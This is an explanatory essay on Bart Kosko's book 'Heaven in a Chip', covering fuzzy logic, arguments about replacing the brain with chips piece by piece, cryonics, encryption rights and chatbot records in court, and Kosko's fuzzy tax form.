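# Bart Kosko's "Heaven in a Chip" on digital minds and the fuzzy future

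## The book, its author and the idea of fuzziness

*Heaven in a Chip* is a popular science book by the American engineer Bart Kosko. Its central question is whether you would still be you if a computer chip replaced your brain. Kosko answers that surgeons could transfer the mind by replacing the brain with chips piece by piece, and that the mind could then live far longer than a body allows. He discusses the brain last, after spending most of the book applying fuzzy logic to politics, science and the culture of computers. Fuzzy logic is a mathematics of vague concepts in which a statement can be partly true.

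Kosko is a professor of electrical engineering and law at the University of Southern California. He wrote engineering textbooks on neural networks and fuzzy systems, and then *Fuzzy Thinking* (1993), a bestseller that explained the subject to lay readers. His novel *Nanotime* (1998) is a thriller set in 2030, in which half the world's governments pursue an inventor who can turn water into nearly free hydrogen fuel. Publishers Weekly's review, *Nanotime*, lists miniature computers that can replace a human brain among the novel's gadgets, and Kosko argued for such a replacement a year after the novel appeared. SF Encyclopedia's entry, *Kosko, Bart*, explains that the title is his word for time at the speed of a processor, and that several characters change identities at that speed.

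Harmony Books published Kosko's *The Fuzzy Future: From Society and Science to Heaven in a Chip* in hardback in 1999. Three Rivers Press issued the paperback in 2000 under the title *Heaven in a Chip*. Kosko's own list, *Books*, also includes a digital second edition from 2025. The paperback's change of title suited the moment. In the foreword to a 2023 reissue, which appears on Fearless Books' page *Fuzzy Thinking*, Kosko recalls that "fuzzy" had become an insult again by the autumn of 2000, when the two US presidential candidates accused each other of "fuzzy math".

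The book has three parts, titled "Fuzzy Politics", "Fuzzy Science" and "Fuzzy Digital Culture" according to Publishers Weekly's review, *Fuzzy Future* (1999). The chapter on minds in chips ends the third part. Kosko connects fuzziness with digital minds as early as the preface, where he asks whether a mind on a chip would think only in digital black and white or could still have gray thoughts (p. xi, quoted in a reader's review on the Goodreads page for the Spanish edition, *El futuro borroso o el cielo en un chip*).

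### Cool air

A thing is either inside an ordinary set or outside it, but it can belong partly to a fuzzy set. Its membership degree measures how far it belongs, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Kosko's recurring example is "cool air", and in a passage from pages 6 and 7 quoted on Goodreads, he holds that the meaning of the concept is the fuzzy set that defines it. On this view, knowing what someone means by "cool" is knowing the curve that gives each temperature its membership degree.

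Lecture slides from York University in Canada, *Background, Preliminaries and Applications of Fuzzy Logic* (2010), reproduce figures for such a curve from *Fuzzy Logic* (1993), a *Scientific American* article by Kosko and Satoru Isaka. Air at 55°F is 50 percent cool, and air at 68°F is 20 percent cool. Both points fit a triangle that rises from zero at 50°F to full membership at 60°F and falls back to zero at 70°F. On that curve, air at 65°F is also half cool, and air at 75°F is not cool.

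Air that is 20 percent cool must also be 80 percent not cool, because the degrees to which something belongs to a set and to its opposite add up to 100 percent. The same air, at 68°F, is 70 percent "just right". The figures for "cool" and "just right" need not add up to 100, since "just right" is a different concept from "not cool". Partial membership of this kind breaks the law of the excluded middle, Aristotle's principle that a thing either has a property or lacks it. Kosko credits others with the idea. His workshop text *Introduction to Fuzzy Set Theory* (1990) traces it from the many-valued logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, through the curves that the philosopher Max Black drew for vague terms in 1937, to the 1965 paper in which Lotfi Zadeh named fuzzy sets.

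Fuzzy sets like these can control an air conditioner. Suppose one rule is to run the motor slowly if the air is cool, and another is to run it at medium speed if the air is just right. At 68°F both rules apply, the first at 20 percent strength and the second at 70 percent. The controller shrinks the curves for "slow" and "medium" to those percentages of their full height, adds them, and takes the centre of mass of the result. This gives a single motor speed, which is 47 revolutions per minute in Kosko and Isaka's example.

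These percentages measure degree, not probability. A morning that feels 30 percent cool stays 30 percent cool however much anyone learns about it, whereas a 30 percent chance of a cool morning is a forecast that will be settled by noon. An English reviewer of *Fuzzy Thinking*, in the University of York's *Short works* (1996), uses the example of height. Someone who is 70 percent tall does not have a 70 percent chance of being tall, and measuring them more accurately would not settle whether they are.

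Kosko was once more combative about how fuzziness relates to probability than he is now. *Fuzziness vs. Probability* (Kosko, 1990) recast probability as a fuzzy notion, so that if a coin lands heads in six tosses out of ten, the set of all tosses belongs to the set of heads to degree 0.6. In the 2023 foreword he wrote of a "rapprochement", because each rule in a fuzzy system corresponds to a probability curve and the whole system to a weighted mixture of those curves. Vagueness and chance are still different, but the methods for computing with them have partly merged.

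A harder question is where the curve comes from. Kosko (1998), in *Global Stability of Generalized Additive Fuzzy Systems*, describes fuzzy concepts as "deterministic but multivalued", and human judgment or statistical learning has to pick the shape of each set. The shape can change when a new driver gets into the car. The book welcomes this as "conceptual anarchy" (pp. 10–11 in the Goodreads extracts), in which we use the same words to mean different things and smart machines can adapt to each of us. That seems right for an air conditioner, because a driver who feels cold can turn the dial and an engineer can retune the set. It is much less clear what would correct a badly drawn curve for "alive" or "the same person".

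### How fuzzy is a concept?

Some concepts are vaguer than others, and Kosko has a measure for the difference. The fuzziness of a set is the degree to which the set equals its own opposite (p. 12). Write the membership degrees as a₁, a₂ and so on. The opposite set, or complement, then has degrees 1 − a₁, 1 − a₂ and so on. For each thing, take the smaller of its two degrees and add these up, which measures the overlap between the set and its complement. Then take the larger of the two degrees each time and add those up. Fuzziness is the first sum divided by the second:

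fuzziness = Σ min(aᵢ, 1 − aᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, 1 − aᵢ)

A set with two members, of degrees 0.7 and 0.2, has a complement with degrees 0.3 and 0.8. The smaller values for each member are 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 0.5, and the larger are 0.7 and 0.8, which sum to 1.5. The fuzziness is 0.5/1.5, or one third. If both members belong to degree 0.5, the complement equals the set, both sums are 1, and the fuzziness is 1, the maximum. An ordinary set, with degrees of only 0 and 1, has a fuzziness of 0. For a single temperature on the cool-air curve, the formula gives 1 at 55°F, 0 at 60°F and a quarter at 68°F.

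Any sensible measure of fuzziness must give all-or-nothing sets the lowest value and half-and-half sets the highest. The values in between are partly a matter of convention. An older measure based on the logarithmic formula of information theory agrees with Kosko's ratio at both extremes, but for the set with degrees 0.7 and 0.2 it gives about 0.8 rather than a third.

Kosko's favourite examples of maximum fuzziness are the logical paradoxes. If a liar says that he is lying, the statement is exactly as true as its own denial, so its truth value t must satisfy t = 1 − t. This equation has no solution if t can only be 0 or 1, but if truth comes in degrees, t is one half. This handles the classic version, but logicians can recreate the paradox with the sentence "This sentence is not fully true". If its truth value is one half, then it is indeed not fully true, so the sentence appears to be fully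 true.

The heap paradox matters more for the book. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no sand, and no single grain makes the difference. Kosko replies that "this is still a heap" becomes slightly less true with each grain removed, and that an argument loses some truth with each step. If each of a hundred steps is 99 percent true and the truth values multiply, the conclusion is only about 37 percent true. Nine years before *The Fuzzy Future*, his examples of things that shade into their opposites in this way included a brain that loses 5 or 10 percent of its molecules. The same loss of truth affects any argument that moves from brain to chip in small, harmless-looking steps, including Kosko's own.

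### Rule explosion

Fuzzy systems have a serious weakness, which Kosko concedes (p. 142) and calls rule explosion. The number of rules a system needs grows exponentially as variables are added, because each rule combines one fuzzy set from every input variable. A controller that reads only temperature, sorted into five sets (cold, cool, medium, warm and hot), needs five rules. If it also reads humidity, sorted into five sets, it needs a rule for every pairing, or 25 in total. A system with n input variables, k sets per variable and one output needs kⁿ rules. With five sets each, six variables need 5⁶, or 15,625, rules, and ten need nearly ten million. Kosko (2018) reports in *Additive Fuzzy Systems* that tuning a system with just four independent variables often proves intractable.

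He had proved in the early 1990s that a fuzzy system can imitate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes. If the function is drawn as a curve on a graph, each rule is a patch over part of it. Enough small patches will cover the curve, but the theorem does not guarantee that the number needed will be practical. When rules are scarce, it is best to put them on the peaks and troughs, which Kosko calls patching the bumps, though he admits that often even this is not feasible. Anyone who already knows the exact function and can build it into the sets can avoid the problem, but Kosko notes that they would have no need to approximate it.

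Although Kosko champions fuzzy logic, he writes on page 177 that rule explosion "rules out any chance that brains consist of banks of fuzzy systems". A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons. If we treated only 300 of them as variables, each with just two sets, "quiet" and "active", a complete rule table would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Strictly, the count rules out only a brain that works as one giant table. It doesn't rule out a brain made of many small fuzzy systems, each with two or three inputs. Kosko's stronger objection to that picture is that real neural tissue is a tangle of feedback loops and depends on dozens of factors that the models leave out. He has backed off a little from his earlier view. In 1990 he suggested that fuzzy processing may resemble neural processing, but by 1999 he treats fuzzy systems as tools for hard problems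 and says nobody claims that real brains use them. Fuzzy logic in this book is therefore a way to describe borderline cases, not a theory of how minds compute, so the case for moving a mind onto chips can't rely on it as such a theory.

### New grays and old ideas

Kosko makes a broader and looser claim for fuzziness, that the digital age has its own uncertainty principle: "Issues get fuzzier as their parts ..." (pp. xiii–xiv). More facts about a fetus have not made it easier to say when life begins, and knowing exactly how someone crashed a country's banking software does not settle whether the crash was an act of war.

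This is partly right. If a concept depends on a single yes-or-no fact, it can only be true or false. If it depends on the share of ten such facts that hold, it can take eleven values, nine of them between true and false. But more detail does not always make a concept fuzzier. A thermometer that reads to a hundredth of a degree leaves "cool" as fuzzy as before, and a new fact sometimes settles a question, as when a DNA test identifies a child's father. The safer claim is that precision about the parts does not by itself remove vagueness about the whole.

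Reviewers in 1999 were unconvinced, for different reasons. The Publishers Weekly reviewer liked the explanations of neural networks and entropy but suspected that Kosko sometimes used fuzziness as an excuse to string together "concepts already known by other names". The reviewer's example was a square with liberal, conservative, libertarian and populist corners, which Kosko offered as an improvement on the left-right line: "is the idea really Kosko's?" The American libertarian David Nolan had already published a similar chart in 1971. In the Kirkus review, *The Fuzzy Future*, the reviewer objected that "Assumptions abound", found the talk of rules and feedback fuzzy "in the old-fashioned sense" for a general reader, and saw no reason to give up binary logic.

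The charge of relabelling holds for a fair amount of the book. According to the economist Ronald Coase's theorem, people will bargain their way to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. In Kosko's "fuzzy Coase Theorem" (p. 103), the outcome will be approximately efficient if most rights are clear and the costs are small. Few economists would have applied the original more strictly than that, and the word "fuzzy" adds no number that anyone could check.

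This also holds in the engineering, by Kosko's own account. He wrote in 2018 that the sets in a fuzzy system's rules "need not be fuzzy at all". Given enough rules, a system that uses ordinary all-or-nothing sets can also approximate any continuous function, so the power of fuzzy systems may often come more from the patchwork of rules than from the shades of gray. A simple fuzzy system with bell-shaped sets is even the same thing as a standard type of neural network.

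The complaint is weakest where a question has real borderline cases and the usual framework requires a line. Binary logic implies that a single grain of sand marks the border between a heap and a non-heap, and calling a pile 40 percent a heap denies this. Similarly, for a brain that is partly tissue and partly silicon, a fuzzy answer to "would you still be you?" can lie anywhere between yes and no. Fuzzy logic allows such an answer but provides no method for finding the number.

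## Replacing the brain with chips, piece by piece

Other schemes for mind uploading, or moving a person's mind from a brain to a computer, involve what Kosko calls a "binary shock", in which the person dies in flesh and wakes in a chip. In October 1999, soon after the hardback came out, he described a way to avoid the shock. While the patient stays awake, surgeons would replace a small piece of the brain with a chip that does the same job or a better one, then repeat the process until no brain tissue was left. Kosko calls the result a chip mind.

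The Kirkus Reviews reviewer also understood the book's plan as a series of operations that swap the brain's "meat" for chips. According to Coast to Coast AM's *Your New Brain is (Almost) Ready*, Kosko told the television programme *Closer to Truth* that engineers would begin with implants and other supplements and only later build "an outright replacement".

### Moravec's robot surgeon

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined much the same operation more than a decade earlier. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) describes a robot surgeon operating on the brain of a patient who is awake, and Moravec retold the story in his book *Mind Children* (1988). The fullest short version is in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989). The robot lays a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the exposed brain, measures the top few millimetres and writes a program that models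 that layer. A computer beside the table runs the program, and the robot adjusts it until its signals match those of the tissue.

The patient then gets a button that replaces the tissue's signals with the program's, and can press and release it until satisfied that nothing feels different. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, sucks away the idle cells and moves down a layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient looks out of a new body.

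In *Souls in Silicon*, the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl and Moravec (1993) described a way to replace the brain without excavating it. Their patient is terminally ill, with six months to live. Surgeons slide a fine comb of electrical contacts into the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. At first the attached computer only relays and monitors the signals between the halves. Over time it builds a model of the patient's mind, adds messages of its own, and takes over as the brain fails. Pohl and Moravec admitted that the comb would not directly reach some important regions, such as the brainstem.

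Kosko adds little to Moravec's surgery. If his chips sit where the tissue sat, the patient keeps the same body and avoids Moravec's blackout at the end, which is a small binary shock. Kosko also allows chips that are better than the tissue from the start, whereas Moravec's patient thinks at the old speed until the transfer is over. This makes survival harder to argue for, because an improved part no longer behaves like the part it replaces. The main novelty is the fuzzy logic, which lets Kosko say that a patient whose brain is half replaced is the same person to some degree. Moravec had no such scale.

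### Does a smooth path prove survival?

The case for gradual replacement comes down to this argument:

1. A waking patient who swaps a tiny piece of brain for an equivalent chip is still the same person.
2. The same is true of every later swap.
3. If no single swap ends the person, the whole series doesn't either.
4. The series ends with a brain made entirely of chips.
5. So a person can pass from tissue to chips without dying.

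This has the same form as the heap paradox, so a hundred swaps that are each 99 percent true would again leave about 37 percent if the values multiply. Using smaller pieces doesn't help, since ten thousand swaps that are each 99.99 percent true also leave about 37 percent. Lotfi Zadeh's original rule for joining fuzzy statements takes the lowest value, which leaves 99 percent after the hundred swaps. Another standard rule, named after Jan Łukasiewicz, adds up the shortfalls, and a hundred shortfalls of 1 percent leave nothing. Fuzzy logic does not determine which rule suits persons.

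Kosko could answer that each swap preserves the person completely. The conclusion would then follow by ordinary logic, and the argument wouldn't need shades of gray.

Kosko's measure of fuzziness, which divides a set's overlap with its opposite by their union, can't show whether the patient survives. For example (the figures are not Kosko's), a brain that is 25 percent chip belongs to the set of tissue brains to degree 0.75 and to the opposite set to degree 0.25, so its fuzziness is 0.25/0.75, or one third. Fuzziness reaches its maximum of 1 at 50 percent chip and falls back to one third at 75 percent. A brain made only of chips scores 0, the same as an untouched one. The score measures only how mixed the hardware is, so it would return to 0 whether the patient survived or died along the way.

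Even the percentage of a brain that is chip depends on whether one measures by weight or by neurons. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds roughly four fifths of the brain's neurons but makes up about a tenth of its weight. If a chip replaced only a patient's cerebellum, the brain would be about 10 percent chip by weight and about 80 percent by neurons.

I think Kosko's own book gives a reason to doubt that the lack of a sharp line shows the person survives. In a passage from pages 75 and 76, quoted on Goodreads, he writes that life shades back into not-life at death. On that view an ordinary slow death has no sharp line either, yet the patient still dies, so the lack of a line shows only that nobody could name the exact moment.

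Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, resist the comparison with heaps. Everyone agrees that a mound of sand differs from a single grain, and the puzzle is where the change happens. With uploading, people disagree about whether the start and end of the process differ at all. That is a fair reply to a sceptic who cites the heap as proof that the patient fades away, but it doesn't prove that the patient survives.

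Their distinction between identity and survival helps Kosko more. A man of eighty may remember nothing from childhood, and by some standards he is not the same person as the boy he was, yet nobody thinks the boy died. A patient who ends up 37 percent the same person might also have survived in this sense. That depends on what has to continue for a person to survive, and most philosophers would start with consciousness.

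### Would the chips feel anything?

The philosopher David Chalmers has given the best-known argument that the chips would preserve consciousness. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he assumes that each chip perfectly reproduces the inputs and outputs of the part it replaces, so the patient talks and acts as before. During the swaps, consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade out or stay.

If consciousness vanished suddenly during the replacement, swapping one small part would make the difference between a full inner life and none. If that part were then replaced in ten steps, either the change would become gradual or an even smaller part would make the whole difference. If consciousness faded instead, some patients halfway through might see only in black and white while describing the colours of a sunset and sincerely believing that nothing had changed. They would be completely wrong about their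 own experience even though their reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would stay.

John Searle, a philosopher who argued for decades against the idea that minds are programs, took the other side in a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books. Searle held that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a perfect computer simulation of a stomach would not digest a pizza. He had no objection in principle to an artificial brain made of something other than neurons, but he thought it would have to duplicate whatever in neurons causes consciousness, and that running the right computation does not guarantee this. On this view, a chip could send all the right signals to its neighbours and still contribute nothing to conscious experience.

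Chalmers replies that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, so silicon is no more mysterious than tissue. He also points out that only some simulations have the properties of what they simulate. A simulated computer is a computer, but a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Searle thinks simulating consciousness is like simulating rain, while Chalmers thinks it is like simulating a computer, mainly because of the fading patients.

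The patient's reports may be wrong, since people can be badly mistaken about what they experience. In a rare condition called Anton syndrome, patients who have gone blind insist that they can see, though they walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient would catch a ball. But the chips are built to reproduce the patient's reports, so the reports would be the same whether or not the patient experienced anything. Moravec's button has the same flaw, as does Kosko's waking patient, who can reveal a faulty chip by slurring a word but not a missing experience. The physicist Mark Gubrud argued in 2010 on *The New Atlantis*'s Futurisms blog that failing to notice a change does not prove that you lived through it, since a bomb would kill you before you noticed anything.

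Chalmers still has the stronger argument, because Searle does not say what neurons do, beyond signalling, that matters. But his argument applies only to exact functional duplicates. Kosko wants improved chips, and he told *Closer to Truth* that people could relive and edit their memories on them. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even large enhancements if each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before. Heavy editing of memories would weaken that continuity.

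### The rival in the next room

Even if a chip mind is conscious, it might not be the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave, who has 1 percent of his brain replaced each month for 100 months. Anyone who denies that Dave survives has to say either that one of the replacements killed him or that he died gradually. If the replaced pieces are small enough, the first answer implies that replacing a single neuron can kill a person. The second raises the worry that the normal turnover of matter in our brains is slowly killing all of us. Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival.

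In a variant of Moravec's operation, an assistant saves the cells that the surgeon removes, keeps them alive and puts them back together. Two people then wake up, one with chips and an unbroken stream of consciousness, the other with all of Dave's original tissue. They are different people, so they can't both be Dave. If the chip mind is not Dave when the other person exists, it would be odd if throwing the tissue away made it Dave.

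One reply is that Dave is whichever candidate has the closest tie to him. His survival then depends on what an assistant does in another room, which many people find unacceptable. The philosopher Derek Parfit's work suggests instead that Dave survives as both, and that this kind of survival matters more than strict identity. This leaves open who owns Dave's house. Degrees of identity don't settle ownership either, since both claimants could be 90 percent Dave. The two percentages don't have to add up to 100, just as those for "cool" and "just right" don't.

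Kosko's best reply would be that the chip mind is the real Dave because its waking activity was never interrupted, and the rebuilt brain is a copy made of old materials. This would also explain why a binary shock is worse. But surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain has no electrical activity, and we think the same person wakes up afterward. So unless those patients died, staying the same person can't require unbroken activity.

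Wiley and Koene go further and deny that the gradual route has any advantage over scan-and-copy, in which technicians record a brain's structure and run or build a replica from it. Gradual replacement need not be slow. Finishing in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in one day would mean replacing a million a second. Nobody can say how fast the replacement would have to be for the person to die rather than survive. The gradual route also changes where the brain's work is done, because a device some tens of microns away takes over each neuron's job. They ask why a move of a few metres should be harmful if a move of a few microns is not.

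Their argument assumes that two identical end products must have the same claim to be Dave. How each was made might matter, as it does for paintings, where a perfect forgery is still not the original. Philosophers are split on a similar question. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38 percent of 931 professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people would survive a teleporter that rebuilt them from new matter, and 31 percent thought they would die.

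Even so, Kosko's preference for small steps makes sense. If history matters, gradual replacement is safer than sudden replacement, and if it doesn't, going slowly only adds the risks of more surgery. Chalmers still called gradual replacement the safest case in a 2022 conference conversation with the cryonics advocate Max More, printed in Cryonics magazine (2024).

Replacing the brain in small steps, however, protects the patient from a binary shock only during the move to chips. Chips can burn or break, so Moravec proposed keeping copies of the mind in many places and loading one into a new machine after an accident. Whoever wakes from such a copy has still gone through a binary shock. A chip mind that refused to rely on copies would have to avoid every fatal accident for as long as it hoped to live.

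### Deathists and the frozen

Kosko thinks most people never consider these questions because they are "deathists", who think death is as natural and inevitable as taxes (p. 246, in the Goodreads extracts). He asks why conquering death is not society's supreme goal. His evidence is that fewer than a thousand people had signed up for cryonics when he wrote. Cryonics is the storage of the dead at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. He calls those who signed up the experimental group in a social experiment, and the rest of humanity the control group by default.

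Kosko has publicly supported cryonics, and Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, has listed him on its scientific advisory board. Cryonics has grown slowly. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *For $200,000 you can have your body cryogenically preserved after death* (2023), Alcor had about 1,500 members and more than 200 bodies or heads in storage. Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024) reports another 200 at the Cryonics Institute. Nobody has yet revived any of the people preserved.

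Low enrolment is weak evidence of deathism. Someone who wants very much to live may doubt that revival will ever work, or may not have $200,000. Others expect to survive death in another way. The interviewer Zoh Hieronimus argued with Kosko about whether technological immortality was desirable, and her objection was considered rather than a default acceptance of death. She explained in Zohara Online's *Hieronimusing* (2001) that she took the soul, not the body, to be central to human life. She also feared that merging with machines would lead to enslavement.

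Cryonics also fits poorly with gradual replacement, which needs a living, waking brain. A frozen patient has already been through the interruption that Kosko wants to avoid. Doctors could in principle revive the brain first and then replace it piece by piece, as Chalmers describes. But he told More that uploading from a frozen brain might become possible decades before safe revival. Cryonicists would then have to choose between uploading from a scan and waiting longer to be revived, and waiting for the original brain would seem the more conservative choice.

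### A heaven with term limits

The book ends by comparing the chip with the religious afterlife (pp. 255–256). Kosko holds that just rewards and punishments must be proportional to a person's deeds, and that "No finite sum of finite good deeds adds up to an infinite reward." He concludes that a just heaven would limit each person's stay according to the good they did in life, and that religions contradict themselves when they offer eternity in return for good behaviour.

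The arithmetic is fine, but the argument works only if people earn heaven. Many Christians, especially Protestants, believe that nobody earns it and that God gives it freely. A gift greater than someone deserves is not unjust in the way an excessive punishment is, so Kosko's reasoning works much better against an eternal hell. An endless stay in heaven also need not be an infinite reward. If each century were worth half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed twice the value of the first.

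Kosko believes that a chip heaven avoids the problem. He does not promise eternity, since the best version will be "only an engineering approximation" and a finite universe limits how long it can run. But if justice is measure for measure, places on the chip should also go to good people, and nothing in the technology ensures that. Chalmers expected money and power to matter more than goodness. He told More that privileged people would probably get virtual worlds with some real autonomy, while the free or cheap worlds for everyone else might manipulate their residents as social media does now.

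Some scholars see this kind of hope as religion in secular form. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) examines transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including death. She considers the wish to improve bodies and minds in the present straightforwardly secular. But she argues that the hope of immortality inside computers adopts religious ideas about the end of the world and gives technology the power to save. Gubrud charges more sharply that uploaders use words such as "pattern" in place of "soul" to explain what moves from brain to machine. He reports that the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, a transhumanist who would love to be uploaded, had reached the same conclusion.

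Kosko would hardly deny the resemblance to religion, since he put heaven in his title and offers the chip as science's rival to the religious version. Sharing a hope with religion doesn't make the engineering false, and medicine also took over work that people once left to prayer. Gubrud's charge is more serious for scan-and-copy, where something has to cross from one body to another, than for gradual replacement, where the patient's brain keeps working while its parts change. But even with gradual replacement, tests could show that every chip sends the right signals without showing that the same patient is still receiving them.

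## Proposals on taxes, abortion, encryption and war

Anyone who got into a chip mind could copy it, read it or change it, so Kosko thinks that people who store their identity as bits will need strong encryption. His case for encryption is part of his broader libertarian politics. He writes that more shades of gray mean more choices, but some people "want to use force to reduce other's choices", and the result is politics (p. 26, in the Goodreads extracts). The Kirkus reviewer traced his views to the British philosophers from Hume to Mill and to Henry George, the American economist who wanted to tax land instead of work.

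### The right to code our bits

Kosko calls for a Digital Rights Act (p. 239) that would guarantee a right to "code our bits in our own way". Ideally it would be a constitutional amendment, and at least a federal law. He presents it as an extension of the First Amendment's protection of speech. If a message in a private code is speech, a government that bans the code is restricting speech.

Encryption policy was still in dispute in 1999. The US government had restricted exports of strong encryption for most of the decade, and the usual limit for ordinary software was a 40-bit key. That allows about a trillion possible keys, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, also suggested regulating sales inside the United States, but Communications of the ACM credits companies and libertarians of the left and right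 with helping to defeat him. In September 1999, just as the hardback came out, the Clinton administration announced that it would drop most of the export limits.

Several appeals courts also appeared to agree that encryption was protected speech, according to a summary by the lawyer Victoria Baranetsky that Schneier (2017) reproduces in *Encryption Policy and Freedom of the Press*. But one of them withdrew its opinion, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, and never issued another. So Kosko got much of what he wanted without his Act, though partly through export rules that a later government could tighten again.

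Kosko expected more trouble from software agents. An agent is useful only if people give it information, and he warned that the state would step in unless people found their own ways to stop agents from disclosing it. Encryption alone can't stop this. It can protect a question on its way to a chatbot, but today's chatbots work on readable text, and the company that runs one often keeps a copy.

American judges have ruled on several such copies. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out a defence, and the FBI later seized about 31 documents recording the chats. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that prosecutors could read them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality,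 because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to keep the chats, train on them and pass them to regulators. Rakoff added that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

A magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, protecting a self-represented plaintiff's chatbot sessions as preparation for a lawsuit. He wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons", a passage quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*. A criticism of Rakoff in Lawfare also relies on the comparison with tools. It points out that a law firm can store privileged files in the cloud without losing the privilege, as long as the provider takes reasonable care. Rakoff replied to a similar argument that a privilege needs a trusting human relationship, which nobody has with Claude.

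Courts have also ordered much larger disclosures. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, to news organisations and others suing it over copyright. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he gave weight to users having volunteered the material. In December 2026 another judge ordered the release of ChatGPT's exchanges with the person who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Owen's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fought to keep them secret.

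A company may also volunteer what it knows. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a Florida case in which OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The user later pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Many people would want a company to report such plans, which makes it harder to defend a rule that agents must always keep secrets.

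Kosko was right about where the problem would arise, but his Act deals with the easier half of it, because a right to scramble data doesn't help when someone else lawfully holds a readable copy. A chip mind running on a company's computers would be in the same position as a ChatGPT user, except that the records could include every thought it had. A chip in its owner's skull would be safer, although the police could still try to seize it, as they seized Heppner's devices. Kosko also wants a hard line that the state may not cross, not a fuzzy one, and he bases it on free speech and distrust of government.

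### A tax form with choices

On Kosko's fuzzy tax form (pp. 60–64), half of a person's tax goes to general revenues for Congress to spend as it does now. The taxpayer divides the other half among nine or ten categories, such as environmental cleanup, foreign aid and national defence. In a 1999 interview Kosko said he would settle for starting at 1 percent. The idea is older than the book, as his list of *Selected Op-Ed Articles* includes a newspaper piece called "The Fuzzy Tax Form" from April 1995.

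Here is how a taxpayer who owes $10,000 might fill in each version:

| Category | Share of the chosen part | If taxpayers direct 50% | If taxpayers direct 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 40% | $2,000 | $40 |
| Environmental cleanup | 30% | $1,500 | $30 |
| Law enforcement | 20% | $1,000 | $20 |
| National defence | 10% | $500 | $10 |
| General revenues | none | $5,000 | $9,900 |

Kosko complains that the ordinary tax form has no direct way to match what people want with what the government supplies (p. 64), so the match depends on how well politicians guess. Letting people help direct their taxes might also make them cheat less. The law professors David Schizer and Yair Listokin defended a similar idea, which they "believe but cannot prove", in a paper whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Schizer & Listokin* (2012).

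Tax choice has some experimental support. *Seeing Where the Money Went* (Porter and Kendall, 2011) introduced early work on the idea by the marketing scholar Cait Lamberton. In a later laboratory experiment, Lamberton and two colleagues let people say how they wanted a tax spent, and compliance rose by about 16 percent. But those preferences were not binding. If asking people is enough to make them more honest, a government could get that benefit from a survey and keep control of the money.

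The main problem with the form is that Congress can offset taxpayers' choices. Suppose Congress wants to spend $100 billion on health and taxpayers direct $30 billion there. Congress can then add only $70 billion from general revenues, and health still gets $100 billion. Taxpayers can raise a category's total only by directing more to it than Congress would have spent anyway.

Grist's *What if Americans had a say* (2011) quotes a calculation that if Americans directed 10 percent of $2 trillion in taxes, and chose as they had in the research, the Environmental Protection Agency would get an extra $9.6 billion on top of a budget of about $10.5 billion. The calculation ignores the possibility that Congress would cut its own grant in response. Starting at Kosko's 1 percent would make the scheme easier to try, but the same choices would bring in about $1 billion, which Congress could more easily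 cancel out.

The form also gives rich people more say. Someone with a tax bill of $100,000 would direct ten times as much as the taxpayer in the table, and someone too poor to owe income tax would direct nothing. Kosko recommends the form because it gives "a direct say to those who pay", so he doesn't treat this inequality as a flaw. His premise that influence should depend on taxes paid is political, and people who believe in one vote per person have no reason to accept it.

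Italy's "otto per mille" (eight per thousand) avoids the problem. Since 1990 Italian taxpayers have chosen whether the state or one of several religious bodies should get a share of a fund worth 0.8 percent of income tax. Each taxpayer's choice counts equally, however much tax they pay. But fewer than half of taxpayers choose, and the law divides the share of those who don't in the same proportions as the choices of those who do. The Catholic Church therefore gets most of the money, although only about a third of taxpayers pick it.

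Americans have shown even less interest in the choice they already have. Their tax form lets them direct $3 to a fund for presidential campaigns, and the Cato Institute's *We Should Get to Decide How Government Spends Our Taxes* reports that 6 percent do so. A form with ten categories might attract more people than a box about campaign finance. But if many people still left it blank, whoever wrote the rule for blank forms could control much of the money.

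The fuzzy tax form would only move the decision about how to divide the budget from Congress to taxpayers. Despite its name, it doesn't use fuzzy logic. A taxpayer who sends 10 percent to defence isn't claiming that anything is partly defence, and Congress already divides its budget into percentages.

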